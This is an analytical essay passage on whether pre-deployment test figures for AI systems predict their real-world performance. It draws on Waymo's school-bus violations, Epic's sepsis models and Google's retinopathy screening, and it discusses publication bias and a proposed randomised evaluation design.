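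Waymo also points out that human drivers in Austin used to pass school buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year. That comparison depends on Waymo's share of the traffic around the buses. Waymo's two dozen violations would be a better record than 5,000 human violations in half a year only if its cars made up more than about 0.5% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus.

None of the 32 violations recorded in Austin and Atlanta led to a collision, but this is limited evidence that such violations are safe. If they were independent, the true collision rate could still be up to 9% per violation under the zero-failure rule. A regulator can accept that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do and still require the company to stop them from passing stopped school buses.

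### What the cases have in common

Test figures best predicted performance in use when the later measurement used the same definition of success and the system had been adapted to the site where it would be used. The second Epic model met both conditions. The first Epic model did badly when measured against a new definition of sepsis. Google's accuracy figure remained valid in Thailand, but it covered only one step in a process that also needed a dark room and a working internet connection. Waymo's crash figures were useful as an average but did not predict how the next software release would perform.

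These cases cannot show how often test figures fail to predict performance in use, because they are not a random sample. A hospital that finds a well-known product performing as promised has little reason to write a paper about it. Suppose 100 hospitals check a model, and 90 find it works while 10 find it doesn't. If 9 of the 90 publish and 8 of the 10 do, nearly half of the published studies will report a failure. Developers create the opposite bias when they publish their own good results, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

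In a better study, researchers would list products on the day a regulator authorises them, choose some at random, and record each one's version, test figures and pass criterion before seeing any results from use. They would then measure performance at randomly chosen sites by the same reference standard, count the unusable inputs, and publish every result. Experts would also have to examine the system's negative answers. In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, Riotto, Gasser and colleagues (2024) did this by having two specialists review the photographs of all 1,141 patients in a Swiss screening programme.

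The researchers could then count how many forecasts came true. If a system passes 98% of 2,000 cases drawn at random from use, and nothing changes, its pass rate on another 2,000 should be within about 0.9 percentage points of 98% in 95% of such comparisons. If only 60 of 100 products stayed within their expected range, rather than about 95, regulators would know roughly how much the dossiers had overstated the certainty of their figures.

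That would settle whether test figures predict accuracy in use, but not whether they predict patients' health. Measuring effects on health requires randomised trials, which are scarce, as the title of a 2026 article indicates: *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Two thousand cases per product would also be too few to reveal very rare failures.
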